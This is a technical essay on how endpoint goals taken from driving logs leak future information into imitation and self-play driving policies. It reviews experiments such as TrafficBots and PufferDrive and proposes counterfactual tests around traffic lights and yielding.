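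Yang and colleagues criticise the method because its summaries of behaviour can still contain chance events. The network that produces them takes the whole trajectory as input, including what the other car did, so "follow closely" may partly mean "the car in front didn't brake". The worst-case search gives some protection because it also tests each behaviour against unfavourable responses. A later driving method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023), conditions on rewards over a shorter stretch, which the environment has less time to influence. It also makes the policy more cautious where the outcome is uncertain.

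### Whether the remedies work for endpoints

None of these papers tested goals taken from the last position in a driving log, but the diagnosis still applies. When a red light may or may not change, an endpoint beyond the stop line shows that it did, so the goal fails Paster and colleagues' condition.

A gambler who asks for 10 and is unlucky ends up with −10, but a driving policy whose goal lies beyond a light that stays red can still reach the goal by running the light. Paster and colleagues define success as a small distance between the goal and the outcome, and by that measure the drive would be a success. Only a test that counted red-light violations would reveal the failure.

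ESPER's remedy, averaging, could work for endpoints if the drives in each group follow the same path. For the three drives at the junction described earlier, the average endpoint is ½ × 96 + ¼ × 45 + ¼ × 69.6 ≈ 77 m. If all three drives are given this goal, it contains no information about the light and still points straight on. But if a group mixes left turns with right turns, the average may lie inside a building. A designer would therefore have to sort the drives by route first, and could then use the route itself as the goal.

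The information constraint of Yang and colleagues would remove only part of the leak. It prohibits the goal from containing information about events that the history doesn't yet reveal. A light that is already red in the first frame is part of the history, so a goal that repeats its colour satisfies the constraint. In the junction example, the endpoint carried half a bit about whether a red light would change and one bit about its present colour. The constraint would eliminate just the half bit, and the remaining bit is enough for a policy to brake without using the light. A designer could close this gap by also treating the first frame's lights and traffic as chance events, so that the goal has to be independent of them.

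The summary z is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. At run time, Yang and colleagues choose the value they predict will earn the most reward. A navigator provides a destination and a route, so a driving system would still need a way to translate these into a suitable z.

Shortening the horizon, as Li and colleagues do for rewards, would probably make endpoint goals worse. A position one second ahead can't reveal a light change four seconds away, but it shows almost exactly what the driver is about to do. At 12 m/s, a driver who holds speed covers 12 m in the next second, and one who brakes for the light covers 11.2 m. A policy could infer the braking from that difference and would have even less need to use the light.

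The worst-case search of Villaflor and colleagues avoids this problem by not conditioning on an outcome, but it doesn't repair the goal. In their CARLA tests, a route planner supplied the waypoints, the policy's inputs included the distance to the next red light, and the reward included a large penalty for traffic infractions. With an endpoint goal and no such penalty, nothing in the search would count against running a red light on an empty road.

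### Causal confusion, the imitation gap and the goal leak

Causal confusion and the imitation gap can also make a cloned policy drive badly, and neither depends on lucky outcomes. Both are easy to mistake for the goal leak, but they need different fixes.

In causal confusion, the policy has the information it needs but relies on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recorded data, the light is on whenever the driver keeps braking, so the policy can predict most of the braking from the light. On the road, the light comes on only when the policy itself brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead, and it drives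 well.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results from a photorealistic video game. Giving a policy its own past positions reduced its error in predicting held-out expert driving from 0.99 to 0.83, but average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. Both collision figures varied widely between runs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also note, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, that confused policies have a low loss on recordings but perform poorly in closed loop.

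As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. In two simple control tasks, they found the correct inputs within a few tens of trial runs. Asking the expert was ineffective in the video games they tested. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue to these environments themselves. Its own method needs no trial runs but only handles the case where the misleading cue is the policy's previous action.

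The imitation gap arises when the expert can observe something that the policy can't. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to study this gap, gives the example of a policy that has to drive in fog after learning from someone who drove in clear weather. The expert drove fast because the road ahead was visibly clear. A policy that copies this speed in fog is dangerous, and the recordings contain no example of the caution it needs. Cloning failed for the same reason in a maze where the expert could always see the exit and the policy could see only its immediate surroundings. The expert never had to search for the exit, so the policy never learned how. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same restricted view did learn to search.

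Grislain and colleagues used Waymo driving scenes and restricted what the policy could observe, for instance to a four-metre radius. They compared plain cloning with cloning plus a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. With the four-metre view, the penalty reduced the share of drives that left the road from 7.2% to 4.3% but hardly changed collisions. With the full view, it reduced that share from 7.8% to 6.7% and collisions from 22.2% to 21.2%.

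The paper attributes the improvement under the full view to a remaining imitation gap, because human drivers still perceive things the policy cannot, such as the sound of a horn. A simpler explanation is that a penalty for collisions reduces collisions whatever the policy can see. Restricting the view to four metres raised the collision rate of plain cloning by only two percentage points, so the maze demonstrates the imitation gap more clearly than the driving results do.

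The goal leak is the reverse of the imitation gap. During training, the policy has information that the expert didn't have while driving, and it loses this information when a navigator supplies the goal instead.

| Problem | More recordings of the same kind | Interaction with the environment | A better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Sometimes helps; in some of de Haan's tasks the policy still failed | Helps, because a policy that relies on the wrong cue performs badly | Doesn't help, since the right cue is already there; a new input may add another wrong one |
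| Imitation gap | Doesn't help, because the expert's reasons stay hidden | Helps if a reward lets the policy learn behaviour that suits its own view | Helps if it detects what the expert saw |
| Goal leak | Doesn't help, because every new recording brings its own leaking goal | Helps if the goals no longer come from the log and something penalises running the light | Doesn't help, because no sensor can detect a future light change |

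The three problems can occur together. If the red light is in a policy's input but the policy relies on the endpoint to decide when to brake, it has learned the wrong cue, as in causal confusion. But the dashboard light in causal confusion is still there when the policy drives, while a navigator can't supply the endpoint of a drive that hasn't happened yet.

A leaking goal can also hide an imitation gap. For example, the cloned policy of Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) can't observe traffic lights as the recorded drivers could, but the endpoint makes up for much of the missing information. If the developer replaced the endpoints with routes and changed nothing else, the policy couldn't distinguish a red light from a green one on an empty road. Its predictions would get worse, and the developer might wrongly blame the new goals instead of the policy's inability to observe the light.

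## When the endpoint is an input to a policy that imitates

Many traffic forecasting models also use endpoints, first estimating where a vehicle will be in eight seconds and then filling in a path to that point. Zhang and colleagues, whose simulator *TrafficBots* uses one learned policy to drive all the vehicles, accept this practice for forecasting but argue that the same endpoint does harm once a policy takes it as an input and acts on it. Their experiment is probably the most direct test so far of the goal leak in an imitation policy, but its evidence about red lights is weak.

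### Predicting an endpoint and receiving one

A forecasting model that works with endpoints splits the probability of a trajectory τ, given the observation o, into two factors:

p(τ | o) = Σ_g p(g | o) · p(τ | g, o)

The sum runs over the possible endpoints g. The first factor is a forecast of the endpoint, and the second is a forecast of the path to it. In the junction example with a red light that has an even chance of changing after 4 seconds, a good model gives the endpoints at 45 m and 69.6 m a probability of one half each and the endpoint at 96 m zero. The car brakes on the way to either possible endpoint, so the model predicts braking with certainty. The light affects this forecast through the first factor, so the forecast is right even if the second factor does not depend on the light.

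A driving policy uses only the second factor, p(τ | g*, o), because the navigator supplies the goal g*. The navigator doesn't take the light into account, so the light's influence is lost along with p(g | o). The second factor describes drivers who ended up at g*, and for a goal at 96 m, those drivers all had a green light. A model that forecasts perfectly can therefore still run the red light when it drives.

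Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, make a similar distinction for driving instructions in words. A passenger or a navigation app speaks before the manoeuvre, while an annotator writes a label after watching it. The label can't have influenced the driver, but it may predict the manoeuvre very well. They add that training on such labels isn't necessarily a mistake, because a label written afterwards can still describe a meaningful goal. An endpoint goal is in effect an unusually detailed label that a program writes afterwards. An annotator might write "goes straight on" for all three drives at the junction, but each has a different endpoint.

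The leak can also affect forecasting if the model forecasts by driving. TrafficBots samples a goal for each vehicle at the start, and the policy then drives towards it for eight seconds. The network that predicts these goals receives only the map and the vehicle's own past, so it can easily pick a place beyond a red light. This creates the same conflict as when a policy follows a navigator.

### The TrafficBots experiment

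Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on the Waymo scenes and gave each vehicle two private inputs. One is a destination, a piece of the map that usually lies further along the road than the last recorded position. The other is a "personality", a list of 16 numbers meant to capture driving style. During training, a network computes the personality from the whole recording, including the future, and a penalty limits how much information the personality can add to what is already available from the past. The policy then drives the scene, and the loss measures how far its vehicles depart from the recorded positions, headings and speeds.

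The researchers compared this policy with one that had no destination and one that instead received a goal, the piece of map nearest the vehicle's last recorded position. Normally the policy stops receiving its destination or goal once the vehicle reaches it. A fourth version, "goal w/o navi", changed this rule. The paper's description is ambiguous, but vehicles most likely kept their goals after reaching them, since the standard design already drops them.

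Each version then went through two tests. In the first, the policy received about a second of history, predicted the goals and personalities, and made six attempts at each scene. The minADE score is the average distance from the recorded path in the best attempt, and minFDE is the distance at the end. In the second test, the policy received the true destination or goal and a personality computed from the complete recording, and it drove each scene once. The rates of collisions, red-light running and stopping for no reason come from the second test and cover vehicles only.

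| Version | minADE | minFDE | Collisions | Red lights run | Stopping for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 1.49 m | 3.66 m | 11.5% | 1.31% | 19.1% |
| No destination | 1.53 m | 3.80 m | 11.8% | 1.29% | 19.3% |
| Goal | 1.47 m | 3.44 m | 12.3% | 1.35% | 20.2% |
| Goal, probably kept after arrival | 1.57 m | 3.83 m | 15.1% | 1.40% | 23.3% |

The version with goals had the smallest prediction errors but broke more traffic rules than the version with destinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy conditioned on the goal learns "a wrong causal relationship".

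### How much the experiment supports

The red-light figures are weak support for this conclusion. The goal version and the destination version differ by only 0.04 percentage points, and the version without any destination ran the fewest red lights. The paper gives one figure per version, without error bars. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Neural Policies for Prosocial Navigation* (2024), reprints the same figures. The researchers also tested twelve versions with unrelated changes, such as how the network represents angles, and ten of them ran more red lights than either goal version. One of the twelve kept the destination but learned by plain behavioural cloning, and its red-light figure was 4.27%.

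The figures for needless stopping are more convincing. The rate was between 18.9% and 19.6% in all 14 versions without a goal, compared with 20.2% and 23.3% in the two versions with one. A leak would produce this pattern, because a vehicle that is already at its endpoint usually stands still until the recording ends. Dropping the goal on arrival should remove most of the effect, and the rate is much lower in the version that does so. A less worrying explanation is that a policy with a place to reach may simply stay there once it arrives.

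The second test took every goal from the vehicle's own recording, which is a more serious problem than the missing error bars because the leak could have helped the policy obey the lights. The test never placed a goal beyond a light that stayed red, as a navigator would, so even repeated runs couldn't have revealed the failure that matters most on the road.

The first test might have revealed it, because the predicted goals could lie beyond a red light. But the paper reports no red-light violation rate for that test. It does report how often predicted trajectories overlapped with other road users, and the rate was slightly higher with goals (0.16) than with destinations (0.15).

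The personality also comes from the whole recording, so even the version without a destination had information about the future in the second test. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy can use the personality to memorise the recording. When they relaxed the penalty on it, the average distance from the recorded positions fell from 0.80 m to 0.47 m, but red-light running rose from 1.31% to 1.56%. They read this as memorisation replacing driving skill. Yet a version with neither a personality nor a destination, and so no information about the future, had a red-light rate of 1.46%, also higher than the goal version's. Because the rate rose both with more information about the future and with none, it is a poor measure of the leak.

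Some of the violations may be label errors. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of the traffic-light states were missing or unknown. Under the original labels, the human drivers ran red lights at an estimated rate of 15.7%. The estimate fell to 2.9% after the researchers used vehicle movements and the usual rules of signal timing to fill in and correct the states. The two papers may count violations differently, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of TrafficBots. But label errors on this scale could easily obscure a difference of 0.04 points. They could also bias the comparison, because a policy that follows the recorded driver closely will cross on a wrongly labelled red whenever the driver did. This may partly explain why the version with the relaxed penalty appeared to run more red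 lights.

Another result in the paper suggests that the lights had little influence on the predictions. In the first test, the policy normally runs as if each light kept its last observed colour. Giving it the true future colours reduced minFDE only from 3.117 m to 3.100 m. These figures come from a model trained for longer than the ones in the table. Perhaps the policy made little use of the lights, or too many of their states were missing for them to help. The average may also hide a larger improvement in the few scenes where a light changed.

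The researchers made the same check for destinations, and supplying the true destination didn't reduce minFDE (3.123 m). A destination therefore seems to reveal very little about how far a vehicle gets in eight seconds. The researchers didn't report results for a policy that receives the true goal but has to guess the personality, which would have measured how much the goal reveals.

The experiment may also understate the leak from an exact endpoint. Its goals were pieces of map up to about 20 m long, so they couldn't distinguish a car standing at the line from one stopped 10 m short of it. The destinations were also an imperfect comparison, because the method that constructs them starts from the last recorded position.

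The experiment gives fairly good evidence that endpoint goals change how an imitating policy behaves near the end of a drive. It doesn't establish that they make the policy run red lights. That claim still rests mainly on the argument from probabilities.

### Failing to yield without an endpoint goal

*TrafficBots V1.5* (Zhang, Sakaridis and Van Gool, 2024) reports that the successor to TrafficBots, which also uses destinations, came third in the 2024 edition of a Waymo competition for simulated traffic. The paper includes no tests of alternative versions, so it adds nothing to the comparison of goals and destinations.

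Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, ran this successor for 60 seconds instead of the competition's eight. The comparison also included SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, and SMART, a learned simulator that had done better than TrafficBots V1.5 in the competition.

| Simulator | Collision rate over 60 s | Off-road rate over 60 s |
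|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| SMART | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 25.1% | 15.3% |

In one scene, a car controlled by TrafficBots V1.5 came out of a side road with a stop sign. It neither stopped nor yielded to a car turning in from the main road, and both cars turned through the junction at the same time.

Endpoint goals didn't cause this, because the policy was given a destination instead of an endpoint. The length of the test is a likely factor, though one scene can't establish the cause. Liang attributes the poor results of learned simulators over long periods to compounding errors. The original TrafficBots also uses one destination for the near future and then drives without any, a design meant for short simulations.

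SMART, which doesn't condition its vehicles on any goal, made a similar mistake in another scene. Its left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which led to several collisions. A policy can therefore fail to learn right of way even without a leaking goal.

### Why scores against the recording reward the leak

Any score that measures distance from the recording rewards information about how the recording ended. Of the drives that begin with a red light, half end at 45 m and half at 69.6 m, and nothing at the start reveals which it will be. A policy that makes a single prediction without the endpoint therefore has an average final error of at least 12.3 m, half the distance between the two. A policy that receives the endpoint can reduce this error to zero without driving any better.

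Scoring only the best of several attempts partly hides this advantage. With six attempts, a model without the endpoint could end three at 45 m and three at 69.6 m, and its best attempt would always be right. The explanation above therefore doesn't account for the smaller minFDE of the goal version of TrafficBots, especially as that test used predicted goals. A better explanation is that predicting where a vehicle will be in eight seconds is closer to what minFDE measures than predicting where it will eventually go.

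Published criticism of open-loop evaluation has focused on other faults, such as penalising valid alternatives. The 2026 comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggests that the objections to distance scores still hold, but that those to open-loop testing in general are weaker than they were.

Two other studies from 2026 show that a good score doesn't reveal which inputs a policy uses. Both tested models that combine camera images with language to output a trajectory. After Martinez-Sanchez and Greer trained four such models further on drives guided by a navigation app, the models' error on drives guided by a passenger fell by 23–59%, but the passenger's instructions still affected their predictions inconsistently. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasons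 that four models generate before outputting a trajectory. Changing the meaning of these reasons altered the trajectories much less than blanking out the camera images did. A model could score well on both its written reasons and its trajectory even if the two were barely related.

Closed-loop evaluation doesn't solve the problem if the goals still come from the recording. The second TrafficBots test was closed-loop, but its goals were as informative as those in training. The score also has to include the relevant violations. *TrafficBots V1.5* notes that the best simulators in the 2024 competition ignored traffic lights altogether, and it suggests that the metrics "might be flawed". Liang describes those metrics as covering speed, acceleration, distances, collisions and leaving the road.

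*DriveZero* found a similar gap in nuPlan, another widely used driving benchmark. Adding a reward for obeying traffic lights reduced the policy's red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of its benchmark scores fell because nuPlan doesn't count these violations.

### Tests that would isolate the leak

A direct test has to separate the light from the goal. Let C(ℓ, g) be the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line within eight seconds when the light is ℓ and the goal is g metres ahead. Two differences then describe what the policy relies on:

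light effect = C(green, 96) − C(red, 96)

goal effect = C(red, 96) − C(red, 45)

A policy that obeys the light has a light effect of 1 and a goal effect of 0, and these values are reversed for a policy that relies entirely on the goal. Both policies cross the line in the first combination, green with a goal at 96 m, and both stop in the last, red with a goal at 45 m. Their effects differ only because of C(red, 96), the combination that never appears in the example's recordings. Testing a green light with a goal at the line is less informative, because a car that stops there may be stopping only because its goal is there.

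To measure the effect of the light, a tester would take scenes in which the recorded driver went through on green, keep the goal and turn the light red. The rest of the scene has to fit the new colour. The policy might follow recorded cars that still cross the line ahead of it, so the test should use approaches with no car in front. The tester must also know the light's true state. *DriveZero* counts a violation only in scenes where the human driver complied. Doing the same here would exclude many of the cases in which a faulty label makes a normal drive look like a violation.

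A policy might also react to the edit merely because the scene has become unusual. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) controls for this when testing whether policies respond to pedestrians. It measures how much the planned path changes when the pedestrian is removed from the input, and compares this with the change when the scene is relit to look like night, which shouldn't alter the correct plan. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should change its plan much more when the pedestrian is removed. For a traffic light, the equivalent control would be to change a signal for a lane the car isn't using.

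*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes changes to a scene in text. In one question, the model's command is to turn left, and the text adds a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing. The model must answer whether it would need to brake or steer differently, then output its positions for the next three seconds. The command stays the same, so a change in the trajectory can't come from the goal. A similar question about a light turning red would be easy to write, but it would test how a model responds to a description, and many driving policies don't take text as input.

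To test for the goal effect, the tester keeps the light red and moves the goal along the same lane, from the stop line to several hundred metres beyond it. A policy that obeys the light stops every time, while one that relies on the goal should start to cross once the goal is beyond the line. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) found that imitating policies with a target point as input learn a shortcut from its position, although there the shortcut helps them recover from steering errors.

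The test by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer has the same form, with spoken directions as the goal. They froze the camera images and the car's recent motion 15, 5 and 0 m before the stop line, then asked each model for every legal manoeuvre at the junction. The data covered 321 approaches to 117 junctions. When the directions differed from the recorded turn, one model, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed them after further training more often than it made the same manoeuvre without instruction, by 31 percentage points at 15 m and 18 points at 5 m. The researchers scored the direction of the turn, so the results don't show whether a changed instruction would also make a model drive through a red light.

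Tests that make small changes to the goal also need a control. When Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of a model's reasons, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any new wording can shift a trajectory slightly. A tester could similarly subtract the effect of moving the goal position a metre or two without crossing the stop line.

**Delaying the green light.** Scenes in which the light changes from red to green should be scored separately, because they are the only ones where the endpoint gives the policy information that no sensor could have detected. A simple first step is to compare a policy's error with and without the endpoint in those scenes alone. If they make up 2% of the data, cutting the error by 12.3 m in each one lowers the overall average by only 0.25 m, which is easy to overlook.

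A stronger test changes when the light turns green. In the example, it turns green after 4 seconds and the goal is at 69.6 m. Suppose the tester keeps this goal but delays the green until 7 seconds. A policy that responds to the light keeps braking, but one that relies on the goal accelerates at 4 seconds, as the recorded driver did, and reaches the line about 1.5 seconds later, while the light is still red. The test doesn't need an unusual goal, and it would expose a policy that appears to respond to the light only because it slows down at the right moment.

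The leak also affects yielding, which may be the more common case. *CaFe* includes a method for finding why a vehicle slowed down, stopped or changed lanes. It simulates a "ghost" of the vehicle that continues as if it had not reacted, then identifies the first road user or red light the ghost would have met. In the Waymo data, this method found an average of 10.2 reactions per scene, 1.6 of them to red lights. A test limited to traffic lights would therefore miss most of the cases where an endpoint could reveal why a driver slowed down.

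The leakage test in *CaFe* would need changes to detect this form of the leak, because it checks for private information that passes from one vehicle to another, while an endpoint is given to a vehicle as its own goal. Instructions can cause an equivalent problem, which *CaFe* avoids by never stating in them when a reaction happens and by giving the reacting vehicles no instruction during evaluation. The paper leaves goal points for future work.

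A simple alternative would be to keep the goal from a driver who yielded and delete the other car from the scene. A policy that had learned to yield would then drive on. If it still slowed down, the goal would be the most likely reason.

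## When reaching the endpoint is the reward

A cloned policy can use the endpoint to predict when the recorded driver braked. Self-play has no recorded actions to predict. The simulator rewards the policy for reaching the endpoint and penalises crashes, but doesn't otherwise specify how to drive. Here the endpoint is harmful because it determines which situations the policy practises, and removes many of those in which a driver has to wait.

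### From Nocturne to PufferDrive

Nocturne (Vinitsky et al., 2022) introduced the reward design that later work followed. A vehicle that matched the expert's final position, speed and heading within eight seconds received a reward of 80, one point for each step in the episode, and left the simulation. In the experiments, vehicles also received a small reward at every step for being close to each target. The speed term was 0.2 × (1 − |v − v_g| / 40), where v is the vehicle's speed and v_g is the expert's final speed. If the recorded driver ended at a standstill, this term was 0.14 per step for a car moving at 12 m/s and 0.20 for a stationary one. It therefore favoured slowing down whenever the recorded driver had stopped, whatever the reason for the stop.

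Some goals looked illogical, such as a full stop in the middle of a highway, often because the driver had joined a queue that the recording car couldn't see. The researchers kept these goals because a human driver had ended up there. In the queue cases, the goal leaks the driver's stop without any traffic light in the scene. The policy is rewarded for stopping on what looks like an open road, because the cars that made the driver stop aren't in its observations.

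Later work made position alone the goal. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, a vehicle reached its goal by coming within two metres of its last logged position, though its inputs still included the recorded driver's speed and heading at that point. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which raised its speed from about 2,000 steps a second to over a million. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the last recorded position and used no collision penalty in their reported experiments. They describe the resulting drivers as "extremely aggressive about reaching their goals" and suggest using them to stress-test other driving systems.

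All these simulators remove a vehicle when it reaches the endpoint, for similar reasons. The recording doesn't show where the driver went next, so Kazemkhani and colleagues found it unclear where the vehicle should go. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) call the question "ill-defined".

In their 2025 results, the policy reached 99.8% of goals, but that figure includes many vehicles that start beside their goals and only have to stay put. Without those vehicles, the policy reached 99.4% of goals, 0.5% of vehicles collided and 0.6% left the road, which is still a large improvement on Nocturne.

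PufferDrive, the successor to GPUDrive, differs mainly in being faster. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 10,000 Waymo scenes takes about two hours, down from about 24 with GPUDrive. Developers can choose what happens when a vehicle reaches its goal. By default, it returns to its starting point and every other vehicle disappears, so it repeats the drive on an empty road (Emerge Lab, *PufferDrive simulator guide*). It can also stop in place or receive a new goal from the road network. Many studies still remove vehicles that reach their goals, including *Comfort by Construction* (2026), which trained policies on 80,000 Waymo scenes.

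| Work | Condition for reaching the goal | Success in self-play | Collisions in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne, 2022 | Within 1 m, with matching speed and heading | 71.7% of goals | 20.3%, including road edges |
| GPUDrive, 2024 | Within an adjustable distance | 95% of goals, in training scenes | Part of the remaining 5% |
| Reliable sim agents, 2025 | Within 2 m | 99.8% of goals | 0.44% |
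| Plain self-play in PufferDrive, 2026 | Within 2 m | 99.9% of the route, on average | 1.0% |

The rows use different scenes and slightly different measures, so small differences between them mean little. None of the measures includes red-light or stop-sign violations.

### Three approaches to the same light

In the junction example, a car is travelling at 12 m/s, the stop line is 45 m ahead and the recording has 8 seconds left. Suppose the road is otherwise empty, and the simulator gives a reward of 1 and removes the car once it comes within two metres of the endpoint. The discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, as in the 2025 and 2026 studies by Cornelisse and colleagues. The table compares the recorded driver's discounted return with that of a policy that holds 12 m/s and ignores the light.

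| Light | Endpoint | Return of the recorded driver | Return for holding 12 m/s | Does the car holding 12 m/s cross on red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red throughout | 45 m | 0.55 | 0.70 | No, because it disappears after 43 m |
| Green throughout | 96 m | 0.46 | 0.46 | No |
| Red, then green after 4 s | 69.6 m | 0.46 | 0.57 | Yes, a quarter of a second early |

**If the light stays red throughout**, the endpoint is at the line, and the car counts as having arrived once it has driven 43 m. This takes 3.6 seconds at a constant 12 m/s, while the recorded driver, who braked, took 5.9. The policy therefore gets more reward by not braking. It reaches the endpoint at full speed, two metres before the red light, and is removed from the simulation. Even at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the 2026 study's simulator allows, it would have needed 9 m to stop, so on a real road it would have run the light.

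Accelerating is rewarded even more. At 4 m/s², the strongest acceleration available in the 2025 study, the car covers the 43 m in 2.5 seconds and arrives at about 80 km/h.

Nocturne's stricter goal would have prevented this, because the car would have had to slow almost to a standstill to collect the reward. But it would have learned to brake to match the target speed in its goal, whatever the light showed. PufferDrive also lets developers set a maximum arrival speed, and a low one would have a similar effect.

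When the light stays green, the endpoint is well beyond the junction and the car may drive straight to it. The policy behaves correctly here, but it would also drive there if the light were red.

When the light is red and then turns green, the endpoint is again beyond the line, but the reward now conflicts with the law. A car that holds its speed crosses after 3.75 seconds, just before the light changes, and gets about a quarter more reward than the recorded driver, who waited. If it accelerates at 4 m/s², it crosses 1.4 seconds before the green. Nothing in the reward discourages running the red light unless another vehicle is in the way.

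Under the odds used earlier, half of the approaches have a green light throughout, a quarter have a red one, and a quarter have a light that changes. A policy that ignores lights would therefore commit a violation in only one approach out of four. A tester who watched the recorded scenes might conclude that the policy usually obeys the lights and needs a little more training.

Removing the car at its endpoint hides half of the violations in this example. If the simulator let the car continue, the car would also cross in the scenes where the light stays red, and the violation rate would rise to one in two. Any test that swaps goals or lights should therefore turn removal off, or it will count removed cars as having stopped.

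### What the policy never practises

Removal also prevents queues from forming. Suppose two cars approach the red light, and in the recording the second stops 7 m behind the first. Each car has its own endpoint and disappears on reaching it. The first car has probably disappeared by the time the second arrives, so the second never has to brake or wait behind it.

Some cars stand still throughout the recording, for example because the light was already red when it began. The 2025 study trained its policy only on vehicles that had to drive more than two metres, and GPUDrive has the same default. The filter is sensible for parked cars, since Kazemkhani and colleagues found that 25–75% of the vehicles in many scenes start at or very near their goals. But it also excludes cars that wait at a light throughout. Turning the filter off wouldn't help, because a waiting car would already be at its goal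 and would receive the reward immediately. Either way, the policy isn't trained to stay still until something changes.

By default, PufferDrive sends vehicles back to the start, which could make this worse. After the reset there are no other vehicles to collide with, so the only remaining risk is leaving the road. These repeat drives can improve steering but give vehicles no reason to yield.

Policies in PufferDrive also can't observe traffic lights. Emerge Lab plans to add support for them, along with rewards for law-abiding driving. The 2025 policy could observe stop signs and crosswalks, but its reward gave it no reason to treat them differently from any other part of the road.

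Collision penalties teach some yielding. If cars are crossing the junction, driving into them carries a larger penalty than waiting, so a policy may stop at a busy red light without any rule about lights. It should also set off again as soon as there is a gap. Sisask and colleagues saw this pattern at stop signs, where their reward deliberately had no penalty for failing to stop. The policy stopped when another vehicle was approaching. They reviewed 117 violations, and in 62% there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car had to interact with. In 14%, the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Their goals came from a lane map, so endpoint goals can't have caused the missing stops, and a better goal would not by itself have taught the policy to stop at the signs.

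The yielding that self-play teaches may also depend on who is driving the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with a simple reward for reaching goals without crashing, then tested it in 1,000 highly interactive scenes. It scored 59.5 out of 100 when the same kind of policy drove the other vehicles, 46.7 among cars following a standard set of driving rules, and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Replayed drivers don't react, so part of the drop with them is weak evidence about how the policy yields. The drop with rule-based cars, which do react, is better evidence that the policy had adapted to drivers like itself.

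### Haste, and thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a policy drives when its only reward is for reaching the endpoint. They compared plain self-play with self-play that also keeps the policy close to human driving. Both versions received a reward of 1 for coming within two metres of the last valid logged position and a penalty of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Both trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

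For the human-like version, the researchers first trained a cloned policy, the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of driving by the recording car. They then froze it and added a penalty to the self-play loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E_o [ Σₐ π_H(a | o) · log( π_H(a | o) / π_θ(a | o) ) ]

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, π_H is the anchor and π_θ is the policy in training. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It becomes large when the policy gives a low probability to actions that are likely under the anchor. The average E_o is taken over observations from the policy's own driving, so the anchor also influences the policy in situations that no human driver got into. The weight λ was 0.075.

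| Measure | Plain self-play | Self-play with a human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a drive | 38 steps | 64 steps |
| Error along the route | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Error to the side | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |
| At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road, with replayed traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Drives completed without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

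In plain self-play, the car's error along the route (how far it was ahead of or behind the recorded driver at the same moment) was more than five times its error to the side. The policy took roughly the human path but drove it much too fast. Its average drive lasted 3.8 seconds, whereas the goals came from nine-second recordings.

The anchor more than halved the error along the route. With three hours of human data instead of 30 minutes, the at-fault collision rate was 0.6%. The remaining crashes were also milder. In plain self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely, compared with 2.0% with the anchor. But the car left the road more often, and the share of drives completed without either kind of failure was practically unchanged.

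Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the anchored policy keeps larger distances, avoids cutting in and yields at junctions. They base this on representative videos and give no count of how often each policy yielded. More yielding could explain the lower collision rate, but so could larger gaps and slower driving.

The researchers attribute the fast driving to the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53 after 64, so taking the extra 2.6 seconds reduces the discounted reward by 23%.

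This reward does little to discourage risk, even with a penalty for crashing. Suppose a hurried drive lasts 38 steps and ends either in a collision worth −1, with probability p, or in an arrival worth 1. Its expected return is (1 − 2p) × 0.68, which exceeds the 0.53 of a slow, safe drive as long as p is below about 11%. The actual rate of at-fault collisions was far lower, so the policy had evidently found ways to drive fast without crashing much.

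Discounting also penalizes waiting at a red light. A four-second delay multiplies the value of arriving by 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the policy loses a third of its reward by waiting but nothing by running the light on an empty road. A discount factor of 1 would remove the loss, but the policy would then be indifferent between waiting and driving on. Making it stop for a red light at an empty junction requires something else, such as the red-light penalty in *DriveZero*.

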